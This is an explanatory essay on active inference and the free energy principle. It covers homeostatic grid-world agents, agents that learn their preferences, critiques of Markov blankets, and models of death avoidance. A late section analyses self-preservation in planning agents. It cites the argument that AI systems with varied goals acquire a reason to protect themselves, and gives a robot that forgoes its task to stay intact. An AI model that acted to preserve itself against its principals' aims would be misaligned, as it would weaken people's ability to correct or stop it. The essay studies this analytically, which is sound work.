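The two agents differ mainly in how they treat useless information, as in the previous section's comparison with a reward maximizer. Only the active inference agent will give up some comfort to find out how thirsty it is when there is nothing to drink. Both agents calculate value from the state of their own bodies, so the other contrast that proponents of active inference often draw, that reward comes from outside the agent and preferences from inside, does not apply here.

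*Active inference: demystified and compared* shows how similar preferences and rewards can be in practice. Sajid and colleagues gave a Bayesian reinforcement learner and an active inference agent equivalent goals on a three-by-three frozen lake, with a Frisbee to reach and a hole to avoid. They scored 99.8 and 99.5 out of 100, respectively. When the researchers penalized the hole but gave the agents no reason to reach the Frisbee, both avoided the two places where the hole might be until time ran out, and both scored zero.

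### Three needs in competition

Bodies have several needs at once, and meeting one can make another worse. Grimbly and colleagues built a small world with this conflict to compare two ways to prioritize an urgent need. A thirsty agent could make its thirst signals more precise or increase its preference for water.

The agent moves on a six-by-six grid with one food tile and one water tile, neither of which runs out. Hunger and thirst fall from a maximum of 10 by one level per step, and the agent dies if any need passes its lethal limit. A drink restores a third of the thirst range, but oxygen, which has a maximum of 6, falls by two levels per step in the water and recovers by only one per step on land. This leaves little slack, because in the long run the agent has to drink on about 30 percent of its steps, and oxygen limits its time in the water to at most a third of them.

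The agent receives one of six possible readings for each of its three needs. In the baseline version, each reading is correct 65 percent of the time. In the version with directed precision, the reading for the need the agent believes is closest to its limit is correct 90 percent of the time, and the other two are correct 52.5 percent of the time, which keeps the total the same. Directed precision changes both the signals the body sends and the agent's model of them.

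The version with need-dependent preferences does not change the signals, but updates the agent's scores for food and water at every step. An agent that believes its hunger level is 2 and its thirst level is 8 gives food a score of 13 and water a score of 7. The scores are log preferences, so a difference of 6 makes food about 400 times as likely as water under the agent's preferences. Oxygen has no tile for the agent to seek out, so these preferences protect its oxygen level only when they happen to draw the agent away from the water.

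The researchers tested each version on eleven layouts with eight random seeds. Each run had 20 episodes of 120 steps.

| Version | Share of an episode survived | 95% interval for the change from baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.56 | – |
| Need-dependent preferences | 0.67 | −0.06 to +0.27 |
| Precision directed to the most urgent need | 0.83 | +0.12 to +0.44 |
| Both | 0.94 | +0.18 to +0.56 |

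Directed precision clearly helped, both alone and in combination. The effect of preferences alone is uncertain because the interval ranges from a small loss to a substantial gain. The researchers split the layouts after seeing the results and found that preferences raised survival by 0.36 on the five where the baseline agent did worst and lowered it by 0.11 on the other six. Concentrating on one need seemed to help an agent that was failing but harm one that was already coping.

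To check this, they selected 72 further layouts, sorted them by difficulty using separate runs of the baseline agent, and fixed their analysis in advance. The predicted benefit on difficult layouts did not appear, and the earlier pattern reversed. Averaged over agents with and without directed precision, the effect of preferences on survival was −0.008 on the 24 hardest layouts (interval −0.025 to +0.016), +0.059 on the middle group, and +0.190 on the easiest.

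The difficult layouts may have been too difficult to show an effect. On 51 of the 72 layouts, the baseline agent survived only 10 steps in the sorting runs (0.083 of an episode), which is how long hunger and thirst take to fall from full to empty. It probably did not reach food or water in time. The agent plans only three steps ahead, so a stronger preference for food may not help when food is farther away than that.

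Over all 72 layouts, need-dependent preferences raised survival by 0.080 on average (interval 0.046 to 0.118). Directed precision also raised survival, and the two together raised it by more than the sum of their separate effects. These results support need-dependent preferences on average and in combination with directed precision, but they do not establish when an agent needs them most.

### What each route changes inside the agent

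Signals with the same total reliability can carry slightly different amounts of information. If all six readings are equally likely, the three signals together carry 1.74 nats per step in the baseline version and 1.98 when one of them is 90 percent reliable, or 13 percent more. But the extra information can't fully explain the longer survival. Grimbly and colleagues also tested an agent whose actual signals stayed 65 percent reliable but whose model treated the urgent one as more reliable. On six of the layouts, this agent still survived 0.33 of an episode longer than the baseline.

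Need-dependent preferences mainly affected the agent's body. On the original layouts, they kept the most endangered need farther from its limit by 0.05 of its range, or by 0.11 when combined with directed precision. Directed precision alone made a difference of 0.01, which could have been zero, and mainly made the agent more certain of its needs.

Preferences also changed what the agent learned about its own body, although they do not appear in the learning rule. In a separate, longer run, agents with need-dependent preferences experienced fewer levels of hunger, thirst and oxygen than the baseline agents. Their models were slightly better for the levels they visited but worse across all levels, because they had learned little about the states they avoided.

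Grimbly and colleagues conclude that researchers can't tell from survival alone which mechanism an animal uses, and add that the same is true of homeostatic reinforcement learners. To distinguish the mechanisms, researchers would also have to measure the animal's uncertainty about its body, how close it is to its physiological limits and the range of states it experiences.

The agents learned only how the readings relate to the levels of their needs. The researchers set everything else by hand.

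| Part of the model | What the researchers chose |
|---|---|
| Needs | Hunger, thirst and oxygen, with their ranges and lethal limits |
| Body | How fast each need falls and recovers; the agent starts with a correct model of this |
| World | The positions of the food and water, which the agent knows, and the effects of movement |
| Signals | Six readings per need, the three levels of reliability, and the rule that picks the most urgent need |
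| Preferences | A formula that turns a believed deficit into a score, using a reference level of 15 for needs that never exceed 10 |
| Emergencies | A score of −500 for empty tiles and the other resource when the expected level of hunger or thirst falls below 1 |
| Planning | Three steps ahead, with information about the state of the body counted and information about the model left out |

In this experiment, a fixed formula changes the agent's preferences from moment to moment. These preferences look less like fixed instructions than a constant preference for food would, but they still depend on the formula. Reversing its sign would make the agent's preference for food weakest when it was hungriest.

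### Agents that learned to prefer holes

An agent can learn its preferences from what it usually observes, so a designer doesn't have to write them. Sajid and colleagues did this in the frozen lake task. Their agent keeps a count for each kind of outcome, starting at 1, and adds to it whenever that outcome occurs. An outcome's share of the total count becomes its prior preference.

With three outcomes (good, bad and neutral), five falls into the hole would raise the preference for the bad outcome from 0.33 to 6/8, or 0.75. Fifty falls would raise it to 0.96. The more strongly the agent prefers the hole, the more often it goes there, and each visit adds to the count.

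Sajid and colleagues first let agents learn preferences without learning anything else about the lake. Agents that repeatedly fell into the hole at the start came to prefer it, while others repeatedly reached the Frisbee and came to prefer that. The researchers describe those that preferred the hole as concluding that "I am the sort of creature that enjoys spending time in holes". In another experiment, agents also learned how the lake worked, which gave them a reason to explore it. According to the paper, they stopped exploring after about five trials and went straight to the hole, although a later passage about the same experiment describes a preference for the goal.

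This simulation reproduces the famine problem from the first section, because the rule records what happened regardless of whether it helped the agent. On the lake, the effect grew with time because an agent that fell into the hole stayed there and kept observing it for the rest of its 15 moves.

Sajid and colleagues do not regard the hole-seeking agents as failures, because on their account an active inference agent succeeds if it settles into a consistent way of behaving and keeps to it. This standard is coherent, but an agent can meet it without behaving in a way that would keep an animal alive. The hole-seeking agent persists in the sense that it remains the same kind of agent, and it can do so because falling into the hole does not damage it. An animal that learned to prefer holes full of icy water would drown, even though its behavior was equally consistent.

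A learned preference is more flexible than an ordinary habit. A habit favors a particular sequence of actions whatever its consequences, but a preference for the hole is for an outcome, so an agent whose usual route was blocked would look for another way in. A bad preference can therefore be more harmful than a bad habit, because the agent can plan how to satisfy it under new conditions.

### A sticker on the arm

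*Emergence of Goal-Directed Behaviors via Active Inference with Self-Prior* (Kim, Kanazawa and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar rule to model how infants begin to reach for things. Infants will reach for something on their skin without being hungry or receiving any reward. The simulated agent learns a "self-prior", a distribution over the sensations it usually has, and prefers sensations that fit this distribution. When the researchers put a sticker on the agent's left arm, the touch did not match its past experience, and the agent reached for the sticker with its right hand.

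In the simpler of the two models, the self-prior is a record of how often each sensation has occurred. If each count starts at 1 and the agent spends 98 steps without a sticker, its preferences are 0.99 for a bare arm and 0.01 for a sticker. That is a log difference of 4.6 nats, which gives the agent a strong reason to remove a sticker. If it couldn't remove the sticker and wore it for another 98 steps, the two preferences would be equal and it would no longer have a reason to act. An agent that had always worn a sticker would prefer to keep it.

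Kim and colleagues separate this preference for the familiar from two other parts of expected free energy: a reward for information, which can lead the agent to seek unusual sensations that it would remove under the self-prior, and a fixed set of preferences for whatever it needs to survive. They separate the learned preferences from the survival preferences because a tactile pattern on the arm can vary without endangering the agent, whereas a vital variable can't. The simpler model contains only the learned part, so it does not test whether a self-prior could keep an agent alive. Fixing the survival preferences also avoids the famine problem, because an agent with a self-prior for both touch and glucose could get used to starving as easily as it gets used to a sticker.

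### A bird that prefers to stay in the game

In one of these experiments, learned preferences did favor survival. *Modulation of viability signals for self-regulatory control* (Ovalle and Lucas, 2020) used the video game Flappy Bird, in which a bird falls unless it flaps and has to fly through the gaps between pipes. The researchers withheld the game's usual reward for each gap. They gave the agent its own position, the positions of the obstacles, and an extra signal that was 1 while the bird was in the game and 0 when it was not.

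The agent started with no preference for either value. It estimated from recent readings how often the signal was 1, and used that estimate as its preference. The unskilled bird lasted roughly 19 to 62 steps, so almost all its readings were 1. After 40 readings of 1 and a single 0, for example, a 1 has a surprise of 0.02 nats and a 0 has a surprise of 3.7 nats. The agent therefore acted to avoid a 0, and because crashing produced a 0, it learned to fly between the pipes. As it improved, 1s became more frequent and its preference for them grew stronger.

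The rule is much like the one that produced the hole-seekers, but here the crash adds only a single 0 to the count before the game ends. If the bird had flown for 40 steps and then lain on the ground for 60, recording a 0 at each step, its preference for 0 would have been 0.6, and it would have begun to favor crashing. In general, learning to prefer what is usual protects an agent from dangers that kill quickly, because they leave almost no record, but not from slow harms like hunger or chronic illness, which can fill its experience for a long time before it dies.

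Ovalle and Lucas acknowledge that their agent must be able to measure its own integrity, much as an organism monitors its body. They also note that the early flights provided a starting solution, which the agent then only had to preserve. They chose a signal that tracked whether the bird was still flying, and a game in which an unskilled bird stays up long enough for 1 to become normal, although they did not tell the bird that 1 was good. The agent did not have to discover which of its observations mattered to its survival, and the researchers consider how an agent could do so an unsolved question.

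### How strongly to prefer a goal

A designer who writes the preferences must also decide how sharp to make them. *Prior preferences in active inference agents* (Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri, 2025) compares hard preferences, which put almost all the probability on one state, with soft ones, which spread it over several. It also compares agents that have only a final goal with agents that have a goal for each step.

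All the agents had to cross a three-by-three grid from one corner to the opposite one in four moves, without knowing at first what the moves did. The researchers trained ten agents of each kind for 200 episodes. With a hard goal for every step, all ten reached the corner in every episode from the eighth onward. With a soft goal for every step, some agents still failed occasionally after the main learning phase. Agents with only a final goal did worse, although those with a soft goal did slightly better than those with a hard one. But they learned more about the grid and found all six routes to the corner.

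The failures come from the risk term of expected free energy, because a vague forecast can match a sharp preference better than a confident forecast does. Suppose the agent gives the far corner a preference of 0.92 and each of the other eight squares 0.01. If it knows that a move leads to a particular one of those eight squares, the risk is 4.6 nats. If it considers all nine squares equally likely, the risk is 1.9 nats.

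A successful route passes through three less preferred squares before it reaches the corner, so its total risk is 13.9 nats. An unfamiliar sequence of four moves has a total risk of 7.6 nats, so it scores better on the risk term even if it never reaches the corner. Setting goals for each intermediate step fixes this, because the successful route then matches the preferences at every step and its risk falls to 0.3 nats.

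Torresan and colleagues describe this as an implicit drive to explore, in addition to the terms that reward information. It can be useful, since trying the unfamiliar sequence teaches the agent where it leads. But an agent with a clear goal may also choose a plan because it knows too little about it, so a designer can't predict an agent's behavior from its preferences alone. The agents in the experiment have no bodily needs and can't die, so it shows how preferences guide behavior but not whether they help an agent survive.

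Torresan and colleagues write that goal-directedness does not follow from minimizing free energy alone, and that specifying a preference distribution effectively corresponds to designing a reward function. Their conclusion is significant because they work within active inference.

### The target has to come from somewhere

The four experiments on learned and written preferences differ in how much the designers left to the agent.

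| Experiment | What the designers supplied | What the agent learned | Did the result favor survival? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen lake | Three outcomes to count, with equal starting counts | To prefer the hole or the Frisbee, depending on its early experience | Not consistently; some agents sought the outcome that the game treats as failure |
| Self-prior | Sensations from the arm to record, with no initial preference among them | To prefer the sensations it usually had | Not tested; survival preferences are a separate, fixed part of the theory |
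| Flappy Bird | A signal that is 1 while the bird is in the game | To prefer a reading of 1, and how to keep getting it | Yes, because the signal tracked survival |
| Soft and hard preferences | Every preference | What its moves did | Not tested |

An agent can use the same calculation to keep a body near 37°C, maintain a water level, remove a sticker or return to its hole. This kind of regulation requires only preferences that distinguish between outcomes, actions that affect those outcomes, and a model that predicts the effects well enough. These conditions don't include any particular aim, so the tendency to regulate is conditional by the standard of the first section.

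The framework does not determine which variables the agent regulates or what their targets are. Grimbly and colleagues chose hunger, thirst and oxygen because animals die without food, water and air, but the equations would have worked just as well for three variables with no effect on the agent's survival. In animals, natural selection determines the variables and targets, and the result does not always favor the individual's survival. For example, a male spider leaves his den to mate even though this puts him in danger.

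Even when an agent learns its preferences, someone still has to decide which signals it counts, whether those counts can override its vital needs, and what early experiences supply them. An agent that starts in good conditions and whose failures end quickly can learn targets that sustain it, but the same rule teaches an agent that spends its early life in a hole to return there.

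## From persisting to preferring to survive

The agents that learned their preferences stayed alive only when their signals or early experience happened to favor survival. Proponents of the free energy principle make a more general argument that relies on neither. They hold that anything that persists acts as if it were gathering evidence for its own existence. If this amounted to a preference for survival, everything that persists would have a drive for self-preservation, including stones.

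### From existence to evidence

In *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple*, Friston and colleagues begin the argument with an equation that physicists use for anything subject to chance, in which a system's rate of change is the sum of a regular flow and random fluctuations. The system might be a cell together with the fluid around it. If the cell lasts, it keeps returning to characteristic states, such as a range of temperatures and salt concentrations. The probability of each state is then the share of time the system spends in it.

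The argument also needs a boundary, so Friston and colleagues sort the system's variables into four groups. Internal states are the inside of the thing, and external states are its surroundings. Sensory states affect the inside, which has no direct effect on them. Active states affect the surroundings, which have no direct effect on them. Together, the sensory and active states form the boundary, called a Markov blanket. Once an observer knows the state of the blanket, learning about the inside reveals nothing more about the surroundings. In a single-celled organism, the sensory states can be those of the cell surface, and the active states can be those of the protein filaments beneath it.

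The states a thing usually occupies are the probable ones by definition, and probable states have low surprise. A thing that returns to them after a disturbance therefore moves from higher surprise to lower. For a single variable, the relation is:

average rate of change = −Γ × slope of surprise

Γ is larger when the random fluctuations are stronger. A system with several variables can also circulate among states of equal surprise, as in a heartbeat or a daily rhythm.

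The remaining step is a change of vocabulary. In statistics, the evidence for a model is the probability that the model gives to the data. If the long-run probabilities count as a model of the thing, keeping surprise low means keeping the evidence for that model high. Proponents call this self-evidencing, a term from the philosopher Jakob Hohwy. It means acting to bring about observations that confirm the agent's model of itself as existing.

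### A stone lowers its surprise too

Suppose a stone outdoors tends toward 15°C, losing a tenth of any excess each minute, while wind and passing clouds push its temperature up and down. In the long run, its temperature follows a bell curve centered on 15°C with a standard deviation of 2°C. A temperature of 19°C is 2 nats more surprising than 15°C, while 17°C is only 0.5 nats more surprising, so surprise falls as the stone cools. Γ is 0.4 and, at 19°C, surprise rises by 1 nat per degree, so the formula gives a cooling rate of 0.4°C a minute, which is a tenth of the 4°C excess.

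The stone minimizes surprise, but only because an observer worked out the probabilities from how the stone heats and cools. If someone leaves it in a kiln at 800°C, that soon becomes its usual temperature, and 15°C becomes extremely surprising. The stone retains nothing that could return it to its former usual temperature.

Friston and colleagues restrict the straightforward form of their principle to things with more internal states, and more active states, than sensory states. That may exclude the stone from having anything like beliefs, though its temperature still moves toward lower surprise. For things that qualify, they define the belief encoded by the internal states as the probability of the external states given the sensory ones. Free energy then equals surprise, because the penalty for departing from Bayes' rule is zero by definition. They argue that calling this inference is more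 than "teleological window-dressing" because the most likely behavior of such a thing matches that of a Bayesian filter, a method engineers use to track moving objects. The match supports the claim that the inside of a cell tracks its surroundings, but it doesn't show that the cell has a preference, since a filter can track an aircraft equally well whether it is landing or crashing.

They also point out that the blanket is symmetrical. If we swap the labels "internal" and "external", we can describe the surroundings as tracking the cell. By this reasoning, a pond gathers evidence for its own existence by interacting with a bacterium, just as the bacterium does. If self-evidencing were a drive to survive, the pond would have that drive too.

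Organisms raise a further difficulty, because they eventually stop returning to their characteristic states, and over a long enough period an animal's most characteristic state is death. Suppose an animal has a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying each day. The probability that it is still alive is 0.69 after a year and 0.026 after ten years. Finding it alive after ten years would have a surprise of 3.7 nats, while finding it dead would have a surprise of only 0.03 nats.

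Friston and colleagues avoid this result by considering only the timescale over which the thing exists. This is reasonable for describing a living cell, but it makes death improbable by leaving it out of the description. That low probability therefore can't explain why the cell avoids dying.

### Four meanings of "surviving"

The argument can seem to prove more than it does because "surviving" can mean at least four things: that a system persists, that an observer can describe it as if it expected to persist, that it prefers the conditions that keep it alive, or that it represents its own ending and acts to avoid it.

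| Property | Stone | Bacterium | Planning agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persists | Yes | Yes, while it lives | Only if its body or hardware lasts |
| Behaves as if it expected to persist | Yes, in the sense that any lasting thing does | Yes | Yes, if it lasts |
| Prefers the conditions for life | No | In a limited sense | Only if its preferences favor them |
| Represents its own ending and avoids it | No | Probably not | Only if its model includes that ending and its objective ranks it low |

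At best, the argument from physics establishes the first two. It doesn't justify the step from "probable" to "preferred", and proponents often use one word for both. Da Costa (2023), in *Probabilistic Principles for Biophysics and Neuroscience*, writes that a thing with an attracting stationary state looks as if it returns itself and its environment to a preferred set of states after any disturbance. He identifies the preferred states with the thing's stationary state. In that sense, the stone prefers 15°C until the potter moves it and 800°C afterward.

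A preference in the ordinary sense has to stay fixed while circumstances change, as in the earlier famine example, but the probabilities that an observer calculates from an animal's behavior change with the circumstances.

A bacterium does have something fixed of this kind. In water without sugar, it keeps the receptors and motors that would steer it toward sugar, so we can reasonably say that it prefers sugar in a limited sense. But it seeks a chemical signal, not survival as such. In the 1960s, the biochemist Julius Adler found that *Escherichia coli* also swims toward some chemicals it can't use as food. Natural selection kept the response because such chemicals usually led the cell's ancestors to food.

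To prefer to survive, an agent needs a model that represents its own end and predicts which actions lead to it. It also needs a reason to avoid that end, because an agent with reversed preferences could predict its end accurately and seek it. A diamond can outlast every animal without a model or a preference, because persisting requires neither.

In *Gradient-Free De Novo Learning*, Friston, Parr and colleagues (2025) call the physical account of things that stay in their characteristic states "somewhat tautological", but say one can use it to build a working agent by specifying preferred or characteristic states as priors in a generative model. The programmer still has to choose those states, because the argument from physics applies equally to agents with different ones.

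The same paper, which tests the method on a small arcade game, treats rewards and punishments as different in kind. A reward marks a state that the agent tends to revisit, and a punishment marks one where it is never found. The paper adds that there are many more ways of being dead than alive. The planner first removes every transition that leads to a punished state, then looks for the shortest path to a rewarded one. The agent therefore won't make a transition it has ruled out, however large the reward. But it rules out a transition only after observing the punishment, which works in a game it can replay but not for an animal when the punishment is death.

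### Which things have the right kind of boundary

Critics also dispute the earlier steps, beginning with the blanket. The philosopher Jelle Bruineberg and his colleagues distinguish two uses of the term. A "Pearl blanket", after the computer scientist Judea Pearl, is a statistical tool. Any set of variables in a network model has one, made up of its direct causes, its direct effects and the other causes of those effects. In a model where diet and genes both affect weight, the blanket of "diet" consists of weight and genes, which don't form a physical boundary. A "Friston blanket" is supposed to be a real boundary around a living system. The mathematics of Pearl blankets doesn't show that something has a Friston blanket.

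Researchers have applied Friston blankets to single neurons, eyes, brains and whole organisms, so it is unclear what is supposed to preserve itself. As a human hand develops, the cells between the future fingers die, which separates the fingers. Those cells had membranes, just as the surviving cells do. If having a blanket gave a thing a drive to survive, the cells and the embryo would have conflicting drives, and the argument doesn't determine which would be stronger.

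In *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle*, Biehl, Pollock and Kanai (2020) examine the derivation in Friston's *Life as we know it*. They find that the literature uses two definitions of a blanket, neither of which implies the other. One requires that the inside and outside affect each other only through the boundary. The other requires that they be statistically independent once the present state of the boundary is known.

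One of their counterexamples has four fluctuating quantities, one each for the outside, the sensory states, the active states and the inside. The inside and outside do not directly affect each other, but for any given state of the boundary they still have a correlation of 0.15, because earlier boundary states still influence both.

Biehl and colleagues also examine an extra assumption from later work, which restricts how circulating motion can link the groups. Together with the condition on influence, it leaves the four groups in a chain, so the sensory states no longer affect the inside directly and the active states no longer affect the outside directly. It is therefore doubtful that the names "sensory" and "active" still fit.

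According to the original argument, a system's internal states encode a belief that matches the one given by Bayes' rule. Biehl and colleagues' most damaging result is that this can fail even when the argument's stated conditions are met. Some of the systems they construct have no suitable belief, and in others a suitable belief exists but can differ from the correct one by any amount. The internal states of these systems therefore can't be described as having solved an inference problem.

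Newer versions of the principle attach the belief to the most likely internal state for each state of the blanket. Biehl and colleagues say this is a different proposal, to which their technical critique doesn't apply. But the most likely internal state depends only on the blanket, so it can't contain information about the outside that the blanket lacks. They therefore find it unclear why the belief should belong to the inside of a cell instead of its surface.

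In *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?*, Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues (2021) ask how many systems meet the conditions. They study the simplest relevant systems, which have linear equations and weak links between their parts. Even in these systems, the required blanket and the required absence of circulating links occur together only within a very narrow range of parameters. Systems that meet both requirements need a symmetry between perception and action that would be highly unusual in a living thing. For example, an animal's eyes and legs connect it to its surroundings in different ways.

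Aguilera and colleagues also object that the derivation uses the average change over all the occasions when the blanket is in a given state, while an individual's next move also depends on how it got there. Suppose a bacterium's sensor reads "medium" equally often on its way toward sugar and on its way back. Its average movement at that reading is zero, even though it is always moving. They compare this to saying that a population maximizes its fitness on average, which is little help in predicting what any one animal will do.

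Ramstead and Sakthivadivel (2022) reply in *Some Minimal Notes on Notation and Minima* that the critique identifies a real ambiguity and has helped clarify the scope of the principle. But they argue that it misinterprets surprise and free energy, particularly their slopes and minimum values.

A more substantial repair redefines the blanket. Da Costa writes that the proper boundary is now a blanket over paths, meaning whole histories instead of momentary states. If the inside and outside affect each other only through the boundary, their histories are independent once the boundary's history and the starting states are known. This accounts for the correlation of 0.15, because the blanket now includes the earlier boundary states that caused it. Da Costa also reports a "sparse coupling conjecture" that, in sufficiently complex systems, a blanket over paths implies one over states. Mathematicians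 have proved only part of it.

The repair makes the boundary easier to find, but the objection about individuals still partly applies, because the newer results describe a thing's most likely path and a real cell can depart from it. If the derivation succeeded completely, it would show that the inside of a cell tracks its surroundings and that the cell tends to return to its usual states, but a preference for staying alive would still have to come from something else.

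If the derivation fails, little changes for engineers. Biehl and colleagues note that their objections don't apply when researchers assume from the start that an agent minimizes free energy. Researchers can then look directly for whatever makes that agent avoid death.

### An agent that rates zero energy as improbable

In *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference*, Mylonas and Moreno-Bote (2026) built an agent of this kind. It lives on a five-by-five grid with food sources in two opposite corners. It can hold up to 30 units of energy, loses one per step and gains 15 from a meal. Food appears and disappears at random, and the agent can tell whether a source has food only by standing on it. If its energy reaches zero, it dies and can no longer move.

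The researchers gave the agent an equal preference for every combination of position and energy, except that they assigned zero energy a very low probability. These preferences don't include food, but the agent still seeks it because its model predicts that without food its energy will reach zero. Seeking food is therefore a conditional drive by the standard of the first section, while avoiding zero energy is built into the agent's preferences.

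At a precision of 0.5, which makes its choices fairly random, the agent survived for 539 steps on average. It usually visited both food sources, and the entropy of the places it visited was 2.7 nats, equivalent to dividing its time evenly among about 15 squares. At a precision of 10, it survived for 4,883 steps but spent 99.8 percent of its time on a single food source, and the entropy fell to 0.7 nats, equivalent to two squares.

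The agent stays there because the source provides energy and because waiting there reduces ambiguity, since it is the only place where the agent can see whether that source has food. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote point out that all the uncertainty in this world concerns food, and they expect an active inference agent to explore more widely in a world with more to find out.

### Avoiding death without a preference against it

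They compared this agent with one that follows the maximum occupancy principle, which Moreno-Bote and others proposed as a theory of motivation. The second agent has no preferences among outcomes and gets no reward for information. In the version used here, it tries to keep its future actions as varied as possible, measured by the entropy of its choice of action at each step, with slightly less weight on later steps.

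The agent can move in four directions or stay where it is, so a completely free choice is worth ln 5, or 1.61 nats. Each later step counts for 99 percent of the one before, so an agent that could choose freely forever would collect 161 nats. If it chose freely but starved after ten steps, it would collect only 15.4. By walking straight to food for four steps, it gives up at most 6.3 nats, much less than it can gain by living for many more steps.

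The simulated agent behaves accordingly, roaming and switching between the food sources when it has more than 15 units of energy. With less, its choices become more predictable and it heads for food. It avoids death because a dead agent has only one "action", staying where it is.

For a fair comparison, the researchers picked a precision of 0.8 for the active inference agent. At that setting, its choices were about as variable as the other agent's, and it lived about as long.

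| Behavior at similar lifespan | Active inference | Maximum occupancy |
|---|---|---|
| Trips between food sources per 1,000 steps | 3.8 | 13.3 |
| Share of time spent on a food source | 41% | 26% |
| Share of time two or more steps from the nearest source | 22% | 42% |

At every precision tested, the active inference agent covered the grid less evenly than the maximum occupancy agent. The two agents can therefore survive about equally long while behaving quite differently. A third agent maximized empowerment, the amount of influence it has over its future observations, and also stayed near one source. But it could plan only five steps ahead, too few to take the other source into account.

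The maximum occupancy agent comes closest to deriving self-preservation, because its designers never told it to value energy or life. But its behavior depends on how they modeled death. In this version, only the variety of actions counts, so if the dead agent could still "choose" among five actions that had no effect, being dead would be worth 161 nats. The living agent could get the same amount by acting at random, so it would have no reason to eat. According to Mylonas and Moreno-Bote, *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization* (2025) treats the constraint that keeps the agent alive as explicit in active inference and implicit in maximum occupancy.

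The maximum occupancy agent therefore preserves itself only if its objective values future choices and, in its model, running out of energy ends them. The second condition is a natural one because it describes real death well.

### The price of being dead

In an appendix, Mylonas and Moreno-Bote examine what number an active inference agent should assign to being dead. The agent plans by adding up expected free energy over future steps. A dead agent takes no further steps, so the designer has to supply a total for the missing steps.

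The preferences already imply the right total. If an agent stays dead forever and each step adds the surprise of an unpreferred state, the sum is:

value of death = −ln(preference for death) / (1 − discount)

With a preference of one in a million and a discount of 0.99, this comes to 1,382 nats. The researchers compared that value with two smaller ones. In the table, a preference of 1 means the agent likes death as much as any living state.

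| Value of death, in nats | Implied preference for death | Behavior |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | At low precision, acts almost at random and rates near-starvation above being full |
| 100 | 0.37 | Avoids death but still explores |
| 1,382 | 0.000001 | Lives much longer, but acts almost predictably when energy is low and stays in a small area |

When death carries no penalty, the agent may rate starvation highly because a living agent accumulates ambiguity whenever it is away from food, and death stops this. With the same grid, the same food and nearly the same equations, changing a single number can turn an agent that avoids starving into one that tends toward it. At very high precision, the number makes little difference.

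The researchers used the middle value, 100, for their main results because it produced an agent that both survived and explored. At this setting, the agent gave zero energy a preference of one in a million when evaluating its next step, but acted as if the preference were 0.37 when evaluating everything after death. With the consistent value, it would have been even more cautious. The figure of 3.8 trips per 1,000 steps therefore depends partly on the value the researchers chose.

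### Survival as an end and as a means

Both agents avoid death, but only the active inference agent prefers not to die. The other stays alive because it can't keep acting if it dies. Philosophers would call survival a final goal for the active inference agent, wanted for its own sake, and an instrumental goal for the other, wanted as a means to something else.

Instrumental self-preservation doesn't depend on active inference. Any capable planner may acquire it if reaching its goal takes time and requires the planner to keep functioning. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that AI systems with very different goals would share this reason to protect themselves.

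A delivery robot might assign a preference of 0.95 to "parcel delivered" and 0.05 to "not delivered", with no preference about its own condition. It can take a bridge that has a 30 percent chance of collapsing under it, or a longer but safe road. Ignoring information gain, the expected surprise is 0.93 nats for the bridge and 0.05 for the road. The robot therefore takes the road, as it would if it valued its own survival.

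The two kinds of self-preservation lead to different choices when reaching the goal would destroy the robot. Suppose the only route left runs through a flood that will wreck the robot just after it delivers the parcel. Delivering has a surprise of 0.05 nats and staying home has 3.0, so the robot delivers. If the designer adds a preference of 0.99 for working and 0.01 for being wrecked, the total surprise of delivering rises to 4.7 nats while that of staying home remains about 3.0, so the robot stays home.

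| Situation | Prefers only delivery | Also prefers to keep working |
|---|---|---|
| A risky bridge or a safe road | Takes the road | Takes the road |
| Delivery will wreck the robot | Delivers | Stays home |
| Its last parcel has arrived and the water is rising | Has no reason to move | Moves to safety |

An agent that values survival only as a means won't protect itself unless it has an unfinished goal, a model that links damage to failure, and plans that reach far enough ahead to include the damage. An agent that values survival for its own sake still needs the model and the planning, but no further goal.

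Curiosity can give an agent a reason to stay alive if the agent adds up expected information gain over a long future, because a dead agent can't learn anything. But Mylonas and Moreno-Bote's agent penalizes ambiguity instead of rewarding information directly, and death ends ambiguity as well as learning. When death carried no penalty, the agent's epistemic term gave it no reliable reason to stay alive.

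Final self-preservation is built in by the standard of the first section, because reversing the preference reverses the drive. Instrumental self-preservation is conditional, but its conditions are common among agents that pursue long-term goals. An observer can't tell the two apart by watching an agent avoid danger on the way to its goal, because both robots choose the road instead of the bridge. The difference appears only when the agent's goal conflicts with its survival, or when it has no goal left to pursue.

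## What the framework rules out and how it has been tested

The claim that drives come from free-energy minimization is informative only if some observation would count against it. Proponents accept that experiments can refute specific models built with the free energy principle but not the principle itself. But a model can pass its test because of an assumption the researcher added, so its success isn't necessarily evidence of where a drive comes from.

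### A framework and its models

Seth and colleagues call the principle a framework whose lasting value lies in the testable hypotheses it generates, and they cite the philosopher Imre Lakatos in support. Lakatos held that scientists work within research programmes, each with a hard core of claims that its members don't give up and a belt of auxiliary assumptions that they adjust when a prediction fails. For example, when Uranus strayed from its predicted path, astronomers kept Newton's laws and assumed that an unknown planet was pulling on it, which led to the discovery of Neptune in 1846.

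Lakatos called a programme progressive if such adjustments led to new predictions that came true, and degenerating if they only absorbed known results. Astronomers used the assumption about Neptune to work out where to point their telescopes. A theorist who adds a preference for company to explain why someone leaves a comfortable room has only absorbed a known result, unless the preference also predicts something new, such as how long the person will stay away.

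In a 2018 interview, Friston dismissed falsifiable hypotheses as "a hangover from classical inference". Sun and Firestone find this "a little too clever" and compare the framework to behaviorism, which explained behavior by reinforcement. The concept of reinforcement can't be falsified either, but the thesis that it explains everything people do can be false. Behaviorists could explain any awkward case by saying that the activity was reinforcing in itself. As these additions accumulate, either people turn out not to have all those reinforcers or the thesis becomes trivially true. Active inference can handle awkward cases the same way, by adding prior preferences. Sun and Firestone point out that B. F. Skinner at least had a reason for his approach, since he thought talk of internal mental states was unscientific. They ask what comparable reason there is to redescribe the mind in terms of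 prediction.

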